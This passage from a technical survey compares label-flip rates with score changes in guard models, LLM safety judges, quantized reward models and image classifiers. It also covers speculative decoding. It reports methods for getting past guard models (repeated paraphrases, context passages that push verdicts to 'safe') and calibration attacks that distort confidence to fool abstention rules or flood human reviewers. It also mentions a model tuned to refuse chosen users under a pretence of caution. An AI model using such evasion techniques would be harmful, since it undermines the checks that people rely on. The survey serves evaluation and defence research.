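However, the percentages for the unsafe band may come from very few responses. Pinneri and Louizos don't give the number of responses in each band, but the smaller Granite Guardian's 35.71% matches 5 out of 14, and the smaller ShieldGemma's 53.12% matches 17 out of 32. Multiples of these numbers would also fit. If Granite Guardian's rate was 5 out of 14, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 16% to 61%, which is too wide to rank the models. The safe band must be much larger, because a rate of 0.06% requires at least 1,500 responses.

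The method also pushes the flip rates up because it counts a response as flipped if any of its paraphrases flips. The rates therefore rise with the number of paraphrases.

The paraphrases also don't always preserve the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos tested their filter on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. At its basic setting, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close enough in meaning. A stricter setting raised this to 92% but accepted only 6.5% of the true matches. The jump from 0.21 to 0.90 came from rewriting "Don't let anyone in." as "Prevent any unauthorized access." The second sentence allows authorized access, so the higher score may be partly justified.

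The bands can also make a model look more stable when none of its labels have changed. Temperature scaling reduced the flip rate of ShieldGemma 9B from 50% to 3% in the middle band and from 39% to zero in the unsafe band. Scaling can't change any label at a threshold of 0.5, so it only moved responses from one band to another. When Pinneri and Louizos split the responses at 0.5 instead, the flip rate for unsafe responses was 59% both before and after scaling.

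Their training method, which fine-tunes a guard to give similar scores to all paraphrases of a response, did change the labels. It reduced flips from unsafe to safe in all six models but increased flips from safe to unsafe in five. For ShieldGemma 2B, the first rate fell from 63.6% to 33.8% and the second rose from 0.8% to 3.6%. If 100 of 10,000 responses start as unsafe both before and after training, training prevents about 30 flips among them and adds about 270 among the other 9,900. If all these flips are errors, the trade is worthwhile only if letting a harmful response through is at least nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That is probably true for most guard models, but the flip rate over all responses would still rise, making the model look worse after training.

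### Passages that push verdicts towards "safe"

A perturbation that consistently pushes labels in one direction can cause errors on some inputs and correct them on others. When She et al. attached Wikipedia passages to harmful queries, 72% of the resulting flips changed a correct verdict to a wrong one, and the share of harmful queries that the guards missed rose by 7.3 percentage points on average. They repeated the test on 1,569 harmless queries from collections that tend to trigger false alarms. About 14% of those verdicts flipped, compared with 10.9% for the harmful queries, but only 33% of the flips were from correct to wrong. The passages pushed verdicts towards "safe" in both tests, which corrected many false alarms on the harmless queries.

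Judged by flip rate alone, the passages would have seemed a bigger problem for harmless queries than for harmful ones. The guards' ranking by flip rate also depended on the type of query. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable of the five on harmful queries, where 24% of its verdicts flipped and about 90% of those flips were harmful, but it was the most stable on harmless queries.

The same problem arises when testing a fix. When She and colleagues rewrote the guards' instructions to tell them to ignore the passages, the flip rate on harmful queries fell for three of the five guards, but the harmful share of the flips rose for four. If, for example, the flip rate falls from 10% to 8% while the harmful share rises from 70% to 90%, the rate of new errors rises slightly, from 7.0% to 7.2%. In contrast, letting GPT-oss-120B reason for longer lowered its flip rate by only about half a percentage point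 but lowered the harmful share by 15.6 points.

Flip rates also differed between tasks. When the guards checked a chatbot's responses instead of the queries, 8.4% of verdicts flipped on average, and 64% of a hand-checked sample of 150 flips were harmful. GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable guard on queries but the least stable on responses.

### Flips that should happen

The studies discussed so far made changes that should not have affected the label. Some other changes should affect it, and in those cases a flip is correct.

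In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested both kinds of change on safety judges, language models that read a written policy and a record of an agent's actions and decide whether the agent behaved safely. They rewrote only the policy, not the record. Some rewrites changed just the wording, such as by using the passive voice or moving the exceptions to the front, and three annotators confirmed that the meaning stayed the same. Another rewrite replaced a strict policy with a lenient one.

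| Judge | Identical reruns | Equivalent rewrites, above reruns | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The last column has the highest flip rates, but they are the least concerning because a judge that follows the lenient policy should change some labels from unsafe to safe. Of the 516 flips under that policy, 515 were in that direction.

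A judge can flip verdicts in the right direction but still flip too many or too few. People had labelled every record in the source collection under both a strict and a lenient standard, and the two labels differed for half of the 300 cases in the main sample. If the 200 cases in this test had the same mix, and the policies matched the human standards, a perfect judge would flip about 50% of its verdicts. By that measure, DeepSeek-V3.2 flipped too many and Claude Haiku 4.5 too few.

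The equivalent rewrites should have flipped no more verdicts than rerunning the models with nothing changed. Moving the exceptions caused the largest excess over the reruns, 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts. The reruns are necessary because some verdicts flip even when nothing changes. Each equivalent rewrite flipped about 6% to 10% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts, but its reruns flipped nearly as many.

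Weng and colleagues also report that 18% to 43% of the four smaller judges' flips were unreasonable, meaning they occurred on clear cases under equivalent rewrites. They treat this as an upper bound because moving an exception might change which rule stands out. The figure is a share of all flips, so it is a poor measure of how often a judge goes wrong. Of GPT-5.6-sol's flips, 31% counted as unreasonable, but it had no more flips under equivalent rewrites than in its reruns, so these may just be ordinary variation between runs.

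Sometimes the situation changes while the action stays the same. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) constructs 24 scenarios in which a cautious action becomes harmful, such as logging a problem and waiting for a human when the agent should stop a process immediately. A guard that receives only the action gets the same input in both situations, so it would have a flip rate of zero and be wrong in one of them. A judge that also received the current state caught all 24 harmful actions without blocking any of the correct ones. The paper treats this result as an upper limit because the judge had the same information about the situation as the agent.

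### Quantized reward models

A reward model scores responses, but the software that uses it often keeps only which of two responses scored higher, or which of many scored highest. This choice corresponds to the hard label. Shewale and colleagues found that rounding eight reward models to 4 bits changed between 1.1% and 12.3% of their choices on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs of responses in which one is known to be better.

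Quantizing one 1-billion-parameter model changed 119 of its choices (4.0%), but its accuracy fell by only 0.03 points, from 88.41% to 88.38%, because 60 choices changed for the worse and 59 for the better. If all wrong choices are equally harmful, these flips did almost no net harm. But the quantized model is no longer the one the developer tested, and on other data the improvements and errors may not cancel out.

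The noise formula from the previous section, Φ(−|m|/σ), predicted too many flips in all 30 combinations of reward model and quantizer. For the 1-billion-parameter model, with σ estimated on half the pairs, it predicted that 7.3% of choices in the other half would flip, but only 3.8% did. Most of the excess was in flips from right to wrong, where the formula predicted 1.1 to 2.4 times too many. Its predictions for flips from wrong to right were within 20% in 19 of the 30 combinations. The formula therefore tends to overestimate the damage.

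The formula isn't a safe upper limit on flips for the prompted language models, because it predicted too few in two of six cases. One was the large underestimate already described, and the other was small, with 4.3% predicted and 4.8% observed.

Counting flips directly on a sample often predicts the flip rate better than the formula does. When Shewale and colleagues measured the flip rate on 200 RewardBench pairs and used it to predict the rate on the remaining pairs, the average error was 0.99 points, compared with 2.35 for the formula. The formula did better when the data changed, because it can adjust to the new margins, unlike a single flip rate. After fitting on RewardBench, they predicted flips on a set of mathematics problems, and the formula's average error was 0.59 points, compared with 3.40 for the measured rate.

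Neither method predicts whether the flips will do harm. To test this, Shewale and colleagues gave the reward models 1,260 mathematics problems, each with one correct solution and three wrong ones that another language model had written to be persuasive. They counted how often quantization changed which kind of solution came first:

| Model family and quantizer | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct |
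|---|---|---|
| Skywork, INT4-RTN | 146 | 54 |
| Skywork, NF4 | 73 | 35 |
| GRM, INT4-RTN | 51 | 31 |
| GRM, NF4 | 13 | 41 |

The Skywork rows combine four models and the GRM rows combine two. The NF4 quantizer made the Skywork models worse at this task and the GRM models better, so its effect on one model family does not predict its effect on another. With INT4-RTN, the smallest Skywork model ranked a wrong solution first on 10.5% of problems, up from 5.9%.

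Harmful flips outnumbered helpful ones in most rows because more choices were right to begin with, not because quantisation favours wrong answers. In the Skywork models, wrong choices with small margins flipped 1.5 to 3 times as often as right choices with small margins. More persuasive wrong solutions didn't increase the harm from quantisation either. They often outscored the correct solution in the original model too, so there were fewer correct choices to flip.

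### Picking the best of 64

Reward models often choose one response from many, a method called best-of-N selection. Shewale and colleagues generated 64 candidate solutions for each of 1,000 mathematics problems, then used the original and the quantized reward model to each select the highest-scoring candidate. The table compares the result with the flip rate and the accuracy change on RewardBench.

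| Reward model and quantizer | Pairs flipped | Accuracy change | Different selection | Different final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM 2B, NF4 | 3.0% | −0.60 | 14.6% | 2.6% |
| Skywork 1B, NF4 | 4.0% | −0.03 | 34.5% | 4.5% |
| GRM 2B, INT4-RTN | 5.0% | −0.84 | 22.1% | 4.2% |
| Skywork 0.6B, NF4 | 6.8% | −2.08 | 47.7% | 7.1% |
| Skywork 1B, GPTQ | 9.2% | −4.22 | 42.7% | 6.6% |
| Skywork 0.6B, INT4-RTN | 12.3% | −4.96 | 65.7% | 9.6% |

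The selections changed far more often than the pairwise choices because the best of 64 candidates usually has a runner-up with a similar score, whereas the two responses in a pair can differ by any margin. If the scores follow a normal distribution, two random candidates differ by 1.1 standard deviations on average, while the top two of 64 differ by only about 0.4. The model whose accuracy changed by 0.03 points switched candidates on 33% of problems when choosing from 8 candidates and on 50% when choosing from 64.

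Those last two figures include ties. Rounding left only 32 to 39 distinct values among the 64 scores for a problem, so a tie-breaking rule decided some of the selections. The table's selection column leaves these cases out, so it shows 34.5% instead of 50.3%.

For the same model, 90.7% of these switches were between two solutions with the same answer, so the final answer changed on only 4.5% of problems. The original model was 0.8 points more accurate, with an interval from −0.1 to 1.7, so the effect on accuracy was too small to measure reliably.

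The effect on the final answer depends on the task. The answer changed on 7.2% of the problems from a harder collection and 1.8% of those from an easier one. Two different essays or programs may have no final answer in common, so selecting a different one may change the result. If a developer uses the selected solutions to train another model, a different selection would change the training text even where the answers agree. Shewale and colleagues tested only mathematics problems with an answer that software could check.

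The flip rate on RewardBench correlated somewhat more strongly with the changes in selection than accuracy did (rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.77), though six combinations are too few to be confident about the difference. But the second and third rows show that accuracy can mislead, since the model that lost 28 times as much accuracy changed fewer selections.

### How the next step absorbs or amplifies flips

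Choosing among 64 candidates amplified small changes in the scores, but extracting the final answer then removed most of the effect. Other components either amplify small changes or remove most of their effect.

An agent guard amplifies the effect of flips if one blocked step ends the task. If a perturbation makes the guard wrongly block 1% of steps, independently of each other, it stops 18% of tasks with 20 steps. In practice the blocks aren't independent. The Turkish instruction, for example, had 92% of its steps blocked. Flips that cluster like this affect fewer tasks, but those tasks have little chance of being completed.

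Retrying also makes an attacker more likely to get a flip. If each paraphrase of a harmful message has a 1% chance of changing "unsafe" to "safe", the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is 39%. For a guard model under attack, the any-of-K rate that Pinneri and Louizos report may therefore be more relevant than the average over paraphrases, although it overstates the risk for ordinary users who write a message once.

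A majority vote among several models can absorb flips if the models don't flip on the same inputs. In every pair of judges that Weng and colleagues tested, both judges flipped on fewer than 20% of the cases where at least one did. With three judges, a single flip changes the majority only if the other two disagree. Pairs of judges agreed on 63% to 88% of cases, so if one judge flips 5% of its verdicts at random, the majority flips on about 0.6% to 1.9% of cases. The real figure is probably higher, because a judge is more likely to flip on a difficult case, where the other two are also more likely to disagree.

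## Effects on components that act on the score

A component that uses the score can behave differently even when no label flips. The size of the perturbation needed depends on whether the component calculates with the score, compares it with a threshold or ranks inputs by it.

### Averages and expected costs

Suppose a newsroom uses the classifier's probabilities to plan its day. A sport article takes 10 minutes to edit, a business article 25 and a politics article 40. For the stadium article, the expected editing time is 0.574 × 10 + 0.078 × 25 + 0.348 × 40 = 21.6 minutes.

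Total variation limits how far a perturbation can move any average of this kind. The change is largest if all the probability that moves goes from the cheapest class to the most expensive one, so

change in expected cost ≤ total variation × (highest cost − lowest cost)

The perturbation that flipped the article's label to politics had a total variation of 0.137, so the planner's estimate could change by at most 4.11 minutes. It rose by 4.08 minutes. The perturbation that made the classifier more confident in sport did not flip the label, but it had a total variation of 0.325 and lowered the estimate by 9.0 minutes, more than twice the change caused by the first perturbation.

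Errors in opposite directions partly cancel over a whole day's articles, so a perturbation that shifts every article's score slightly towards sport can damage the plan more than a larger one with no consistent direction.

### Thresholds

A rule that acts when the score is at least τ changes its action only if the score crosses τ, so the relevant margin is the distance from the score to τ, not to the point where the label flips. Suppose a two-class guard blocks a message automatically if its probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.9 and otherwise sends it to a person. A fall from 0.92 to 0.88 changes the action but not the label. The gap between the two logits is 2.44 at a probability of 0.92 and 2.20 at 0.9, so reducing the gap by 0.25 is enough to change the action, while flipping the label requires a reduction of 2.44.

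The flip rate at 0.5 is a poor measure of how often such a rule changes its action, so an engineer should recompute it at the deployed threshold. In TensorFlow's library for evaluating models, the function *tfma.metrics.BooleanFlipRates* does this for two versions of a model. It takes the threshold as a setting and returns the overall flip rate and the rate in each direction. The direction matters too, because a fall below 0.9 takes up a reviewer's time, while a rise above it can block a harmless message without review.

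The margin-density formula also works at a threshold τ if we replace the density of margins at zero with the density of scores at τ and drop the factor of ½. We drop the ½ because scores lie on both sides of τ and can cross it in either direction, whereas margins lie only above zero. Suppose 600 of 10,000 messages score between 0.88 and 0.92, and 100 score between 0.48 and 0.52. The densities are then 1.5 and 0.25 per unit of score. If a perturbation moves scores by 0.02 on average, upwards as often as downwards, about 3% of messages cross a threshold of 0.9 and about 0.5% cross a threshold of 0.5.

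Even a correction that improves calibration can change what a component does with the score. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 1.2 lowers a two-class score of 0.92 to 0.88. Anyone who recalibrates a model has to choose its thresholds again.

An arbitrarily small change can move a score across a threshold, but the harm isn't always large. Suppose a review has a loss of 1, a wrong automatic decision has a loss of 10, and the confidence s is the true probability that the decision is right. The automatic decision then has an expected loss of 10(1 − s), which is below 1 when s is above 0.9. If a perturbation lowers the score from 0.92 to 0.88, the component requests a review, with a loss of 1 instead of an expected 0.8, or 0.2 more. The difference is small because the two actions have almost the same expected loss near a threshold that balances them. This argument fails if the threshold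 was chosen for another reason or if the scores aren't calibrated.

Expected calibration error doesn't detect when a small change in scores moves predictions across a threshold. Suppose a classifier gives 100 predictions a confidence of 0.901, and 90 are correct. After a perturbation, each has a confidence of 0.899. The calibration error is 0.1 percentage points both times, but a rule that requires 0.9 goes from accepting every prediction to accepting none. For a threshold rule, the share of predictions above τ and the error rate among them, before and after the perturbation, are more informative.

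### Rankings and abstention

Some components use only the order of the scores. For example, a moderator with time to read 50 messages a day might read the 50 with the highest probability of being unsafe. The table shows that two messages can swap places in this order without a label flip or a threshold crossing, and that a flip or a crossing can happen without changing the order.

| Scores before | Scores after | Label flips | Crossings of 0.9 | Order changes? |
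|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 and 0.95 | 0.94 and 0.96 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.92 and 0.91 | 0.88 and 0.87 | 0 | 2 | No |
| 0.51 and 0.30 | 0.49 and 0.28 | 1 | 0 | No |

For a ranking, the relevant margin is the gap between two inputs' scores. If no score moves by more than 0.01, only inputs whose scores are within 0.02 of each other can change places. Shifting every score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged.

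With more than two classes, temperature scaling can also change the order of inputs ranked by top probability. Suppose one input's top logit is 1 higher than that of a single competing class, and another input's top logit is 2 higher than those of three equally scored competing classes. Their top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.71. Doubling all the logits changes these to 0.88 and 0.95, which reverses their order.

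An abstention rule answers only when the classifier's confidence is high enough and passes the other inputs to a person. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers. The rule relies on the ranking of inputs by confidence, so it is useful only if wrong predictions tend to have lower confidence than correct ones.

Selective risk, the error rate among the predictions a system keeps, can rise even when the flip rate is zero. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 images correctly, its 20 wrong predictions have the lowest confidence, and a selection rule keeps the 50 most confident predictions. The selective risk is zero. A perturbation then lowers the confidence of the correct predictions and raises that of the wrong ones, without changing any labels, so that all 20 errors are among the 50 predictions kept. The selective risk is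 now 40%, but accuracy is still 80%, and a team that monitors only accuracy and flips would not notice the failure.

### An attack on the order of confidence

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) turned this idea into an attack. The attack computes how the confidence responds to each pixel value and takes one step that lowers the confidence if the prediction is correct or raises it if the prediction is wrong. If the step changes the label, the attack halves the step and tries again, up to 15 times. If every attempt changes the label, it leaves the image unchanged.

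The measure of damage is the average selective risk over all coverages, known as AURC. The table gives results for EfficientNet-B0, an image network that classifies 77.67% of the ImageNet test photographs correctly, when the attacker has full access to the model. The budget is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Budget | In steps out of 255 | AURC | Accuracy |
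|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0.069 | 77.67% |
| 0.00005 | 0.013 | 0.081 | 77.67% |
| 0.0005 | 0.13 | 0.292 | 77.67% |
| 0.005 | 1.3 | 0.553 | 77.67% |

Ranking the predictions at random would give an AURC equal to the overall error rate, 0.223, so at a budget of 0.0005 the confidence scores are already worse than a random ranking. The worst possible ranking puts every wrong prediction first and has an AURC of e(1 − ln e) for an error rate e, which is 0.558 here. The attack with the largest budget comes very close to this maximum. Under this attack, almost all of the 20% most confident predictions were wrong.

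These budgets are much smaller than the usual 8/255 because the attack doesn't need to reach the decision boundary. An 8-bit image file can't store a change of 0.13 steps, so an attacker would have to alter the pixel values after the software decodes the file.

An attacker without access to the model's internals can compute the step on other networks and query the target only for its labels. At a budget of 0.005, this raised EfficientNet-B0's AURC to 0.185, which is harmful but still better than a random order. At a budget of 0.05, the AURC reached 0.301.

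The attack also worked on SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to abstain. One version accepted 77.8% of CIFAR-10 images and misclassified 0.67% of those. An attack with a budget of 0.005 raised the error rate among accepted images to 8.29%. The network misclassified 6.46% of all images, so the rate would have been 8.30% if it had accepted every one of its errors. Nearly all the images it rejected under attack were correctly classified.

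The main practical obstacle is that the attacker needs to know which predictions are wrong. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using a more accurate model's predictions in place of the true labels. Some attackers wouldn't need the labels. For example, someone who wants a lender to lose money could raise the confidence of every "approve" and lower that of every "reject".

### Four attacks on calibration

*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) studies four ways to distort confidence without changing any label. Each attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.05, or about 13 steps out of 255, and used up to 1,000 rounds of random search that needed only the model's scores. The table gives results for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on 500 images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The network's accuracy was about 88% throughout.

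| Attack | What it tries to do | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.6% | 5.2% |
| Underconfidence | Shrink the probability margin | 46.5% | 54.0% |
| Overconfidence | Raise the top probability | 99.6% | 12.4% |
| Maximum miscalibration | Lower confidence if correct, raise it if wrong | 50.2% | 60.6% |
| Random confidence | Move confidence to a random target | 51.4% | 55.8% |

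The underconfidence attack causes most of the damage without using the true labels. It leaves the average confidence at 46.5%, so at most 52% of the images can have a confidence of 0.9 or more. A rule that sends the rest to human reviewers would send them at least 48% of the images, and an attacker could use this to overwhelm them.

Calibration error understates the danger of the overconfidence attack. An accurate network makes few errors, so the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy stays small even when the attack raises its confidence to 100%. On CIFAR-100, the attack even lowered a vision transformer's calibration error from 6.4% to 4.3%, because the network was underconfident before the attack. The attack would still have made its wrong predictions more likely to pass a confidence threshold.

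Lowering confidence also took fewer queries than raising it. For ResNet-50 predictions with about 90% confidence, the attack needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower confidence by at least 10 points and 36.5 to raise it to about 99%. Softmax explains at least part of the difference. In a two-class model, lowering confidence from 90% to 78% (the attack's average result) changes the logit gap by 0.9, while raising it from 90% to 99% changes the gap by 2.4.

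These attacks can be harder to detect than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-100, one existing detector perfectly separated clean images from those altered by the standard version of the random search, scoring 100. It scored between 52 and 72 on the calibration versions, where 50 is no better than guessing. It still detected nearly all the white-box calibration attacks on images of traffic signs.

### Later attacks

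In theory, the maximum-miscalibration attack could raise the calibration error to 1 − q/K, where q is the accuracy and K the number of classes. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 that limit is 99%, but the attack reached only 60.6%. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the gap to the limited number of rounds, but Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, identify a problem with the objective. Shrinking the margin only brings the probabilities of the top two classes closer together, so each can still be near 50%, whereas the lowest possible confidence is 1/K, when all the classes are equally probable.

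Dang and colleagues attack networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as accounts in a payment network. They add or remove links to try to make all the class probabilities equal. Changing a single link can flip a label, so they first estimate how each change would affect the margin, prefer changes that should preserve the label, and try to restore the label if it flips anyway. They report that calibration error increases greatly while accuracy is preserved. In their hypothetical example, a fraudster adds links to both honest and fraudulent accounts, which lowers a fraud score from 99% to 60%. The label is still "fraud", but a system that blocks accounts only above 90% would no longer block this one.

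*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) shows that the operator of a model can also raise the model's uncertainty for a chosen group of users while overall performance stays strong. A service that abstains when confidence is low then refuses those users under the pretence of caution. Defences against altered inputs don't help, because the operator changes the model, not the input. The paper proposes an audit that verifies the reported confidence as a remedy.

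### Defences

Most certificates don't help either, because they cover only the predicted class, as Fillioux and colleagues point out. Obadinma and colleagues tested various other defences against their maximum-miscalibration attack. The table gives ResNet-50's calibration error under attack.

| Defence | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 (objects) | GTSRB (traffic signs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6% | 39.7% | 41.9% |
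| Temperature scaling | 64.3% | 34.7% | 39.6% |
| Training on label-preserving attacks | 50.4% | 26.4% | 32.4% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 43.1% | 7.9% | 16.0% |
| Adversarial Attack on Attackers | 22.5% | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| Compression scaling | 21.8% | 6.5% | 9.7% |

Temperature scaling barely helped, because one temperature for all images can't correct scores that the attacks raise for some images and lower for others. Training on the calibration attacks themselves gave less protection than ordinary adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause misclassification. On CIFAR-100, however, ordinary adversarial training lowered accuracy to 79%, compared with 84% for training on the calibration attacks. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) proposes a related defence that trains on images the model classifies correctly but with low confidence.

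Obadinma and colleagues designed compression scaling as a defense against these attacks. It moves low confidences into a higher and narrower range, which reduces the calibration error because most predictions of an accurate model are correct. But if the mapping preserves the order of the scores, a wrong prediction that the attack moved above a correct one stays above it. A classifier that answers only a fixed share of inputs, chosen by highest confidence, would then make the same errors as before, even though the calibration error is much lower.

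### Does training against label flips protect confidence?

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, argue that adversarial training also helps protect a classifier's uncertainty estimates from attack. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally probable. With two classes, entropy is highest at the decision boundary, so training that makes the boundary harder to reach also makes the highest uncertainty harder to reach.

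Their argument for attacks that raise confidence is less direct. Suppose the true probability of class A for some input is z, and an attacker can change the model's probability by β. They derive that, at the best balance between the two classes, the model gives A a probability of

z − β(2z − 1)

For z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, this is 0.74. An adversarially trained model is therefore less confident before an attack, and an attacker must raise its confidence by more to make it very confident. The derivation covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an equilibrium.

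They then measured the range of entropies that an attack could reach in 23 adversarially trained image networks, with budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Excluding one network for which they consider the attack unreliable, the average range was 0.34 to 0.92 on CIFAR-10, where the maximum entropy is 2.30, and 1.35 to 2.27 on ImageNet, where the maximum is 6.91. Because all 23 networks had adversarial training, these figures don't show how much of the resistance to the attack came from it.

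A narrow range doesn't by itself make a score useful. Before any attack, the network with the narrowest reliable range on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence about 39 percentage points below its accuracy, so most of its correct predictions would probably fall below a confidence threshold of 0.9. At the extreme, a classifier that always reports a confidence of 0.6 has a range of zero, but nobody can use that confidence to decide when to abstain.

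Higher robust accuracy also did not always mean a narrower range. That network kept the correct label on 52% of images under attack, while the network with the widest range on CIFAR-10 kept it on 64%. The widest-range network did worst in another test, which used entropy to separate familiar images from images of classes absent from the training data. Without an attack, an unfamiliar image had higher entropy than a familiar one in 84% of comparisons. After an attack that raised the model's confidence on the unfamiliar images, this fell to 35%, worse than guessing. For five other networks, the figure fell from 82–84% to 64–68%.

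Galil and El-Yaniv tested their attack on an adversarially trained EfficientNet-B0 and found no significant gain in robustness. Their results support this at the largest white-box budget, where the AURC was 0.570, compared with 0.553 for the ordinary network. But at a budget of 0.0005, adversarial training roughly halved the AURC, from 0.292 to 0.145.

Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) compared many adversarial training methods under the same conditions in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, and their results are the strongest evidence against relying on adversarial training. Several methods raised accuracy under attack but made the uncertainty ranking worse, so more of the remaining errors had high confidence and passed the abstention rule. This is compatible with the results of Ledda and colleagues, because confidence can vary within a narrow range and still be higher for wrong predictions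 than for correct ones.

The paper's own method trains a network to output an amount of evidence for each class. It adds 1 to each amount and divides by the total to get probabilities. With three classes, evidence of 8, 0 and 0 gives probabilities of 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09. With no evidence, the three probabilities are equal and the rule abstains. During training, an attack searches for the image change that most distorts the evidence, and the network learns to reduce that distortion. If log(amount + 1) changes by at most ρ for every class, each probability changes by a factor of at most e^(2ρ). With ρ = 0.01, a score of 0.92 can't fall below 0.90. Training reduces ρ but doesn't guarantee an upper limit on it.

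Sournac and colleagues report a better combination of accuracy and uncertainty ranking than earlier methods achieved. However, their main comparison uses AutoAttack, which searches for perturbations that cause wrong labels, so it doesn't establish resistance to an attacker who changes only the confidence without changing any labels.

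## Combining the two measures

Some components use both the label and the score. For example, newsroom software might send an article to the desk that matches its label and use the probabilities to estimate how long the editing will take. The flip rate and the average total variation together bound how much a perturbation can change the output of such a component, but neither is enough alone.

### A bound with two terms

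Suppose the component's output is a number, such as minutes of staff time, that depends on a label and a set of probabilities. Assume that changing only the label changes the output by at most C, and that changing only the probabilities, from p to q, changes it by at most L times their total variation. Then

average change in output ≤ C × flip rate + L × average total variation

This bound is a derivation made here, not a published result, but the proof takes only two lines. Write g(a, p) for the output with label a and probabilities p, and suppose that a perturbation changes the label to b and the probabilities to q. Changing the probabilities first and the label second gives

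|g(b, q) − g(a, p)| ≤ |g(a, q) − g(a, p)| + |g(b, q) − g(a, q)| ≤ L × TV(p, q) + C × [1 if a ≠ b, otherwise 0]

Averaging over the inputs turns the last term into C times the flip rate. The proof holds whether the input or the model changed.

With a flip rate of 2%, an average total variation of 0.03, C = 10 and L = 1, the bound is 0.20 + 0.03 = 0.23 minutes per article. Most of it comes from the flips, so halving the flip rate would lower the bound to 0.13, while halving the total variation would lower it only to 0.215. If the software instead multiplies each probability by an editing time between 10 and 40 minutes, L is 30 and the score term rises to 0.9, which is larger than the flip term.

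A perturbation can come very close to the bound. Suppose the output is the probability of politics, plus 10 if the label is politics. The perturbation that flipped the stadium article from sport to politics had a total variation of 0.137, so the output can change by at most 10.137. It actually changes by 10.135.

The bound is usually much looser than that. Most flips may cause a loss far smaller than C, in which case it is more accurate to sum over the types of flip, using a separate loss for each. Total variation also includes movement between classes that the component treats alike. And because the bound adds up the sizes of the changes, it doesn't account for cancellation between inputs.

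The flip term can be unnecessary. For example, if a component uses only the highest probability, the number it uses never changes by more than the total variation, even when the label flips. Its C is still close to 1, because switching from a class at 0.99 to one at 0.01 would change that number by 0.98. A real flip doesn't do this, because the new label is the class that now has the highest probability.

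A component with a confidence threshold has no finite L, because a tiny change in the score can move it across the threshold. The bound then needs a third term, the effect of a crossing times the share of inputs whose scores cross.

The bound is approximately (C + L) times the average total variation when the flip rate is close to that average, as in Felicio's compressed language models. This approximation fails for Laya with layers deleted, because the scores changed a lot but few labels flipped.

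### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding compares the outputs of two language models, using either their labels or their probabilities. A large model normally runs once for every token it produces. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) proposed a method in which a small draft model generates several tokens and the large target model checks them in a single run. The system keeps the draft tokens before the first rejected one, and the target model supplies the next token. When measuring flips, the target model corresponds to the original classifier and the draft model to the changed one.

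In greedy decoding, the target model always picks its most probable token, so the system accepts a drafted token only if both models have the same top token. The acceptance rate is one minus the flip rate over the tokens the system checks.

In sampled decoding, the output must be a random draw from the target's probabilities p. The draft model draws a token x from its own probabilities q, and the system accepts it with probability p(x)/q(x), or always if this ratio is above 1. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the target gives more probability than the draft does, in proportion to the difference. Each token then appears with exactly the target's probability. The draft supplies the smaller of p(x) and q(x), and the replacements supply the rest. The acceptance rate is therefore

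Σ q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = Σ min(p(x), q(x)) = 1 − TV(p, q)

The last step holds because total variation is the sum of all the amounts by which p exceeds q. *Trees from Marginals* (2026) explains that no other rule can accept a single drafted token more often and keep the target's distribution. A simpler rule would draw one token from each model and accept the drafted token if the two match. If both models had the stadium article's original probabilities, this rule would accept only 46% of tokens, even though the models would be identical.

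*When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (Zhou, Nie and colleagues, 2026) also tests a mixed setting in which the target model samples but the draft model always proposes its top token. The acceptance rate is then the target's probability of that token, so this setting combines the draft's label with the target's score. The table gives the acceptance rates for two pairs of models under each rule.

| Target's probabilities | Draft's probabilities | Both greedy | Sampled target, greedy draft | Both sampled |
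|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.574, 0.348, 0.078 | 0.437, 0.483, 0.080 | 0% | 35% | 86% |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.60, 0.40 | 100% | 99% | 61% |

Greedy decoding is also a special case of the sampled rule. If both models put all their probability on their top token, total variation is 0 when the tokens agree and 1 when they differ, so its average equals the flip rate. Dividing both models' logits by a temperature close to zero has the same effect.

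### Predicting acceptance

Felicio tested whether total variation, measured on fixed text, predicts how many drafted tokens a target model accepts. The test used 43 pairs of models on mathematics problems. The draft model was a compressed copy of the target in 23 pairs and a smaller model from the same family in the other 20. The table gives the average relative error in the predicted flip rate.

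| Draft | From total variation | From KL, calibrated on the same task | From KL, calibrated on a broader collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed copy | 4.3% | 9.3% | 16.6% |
| Smaller model | 3.6% | 12.5% | 43.5% |

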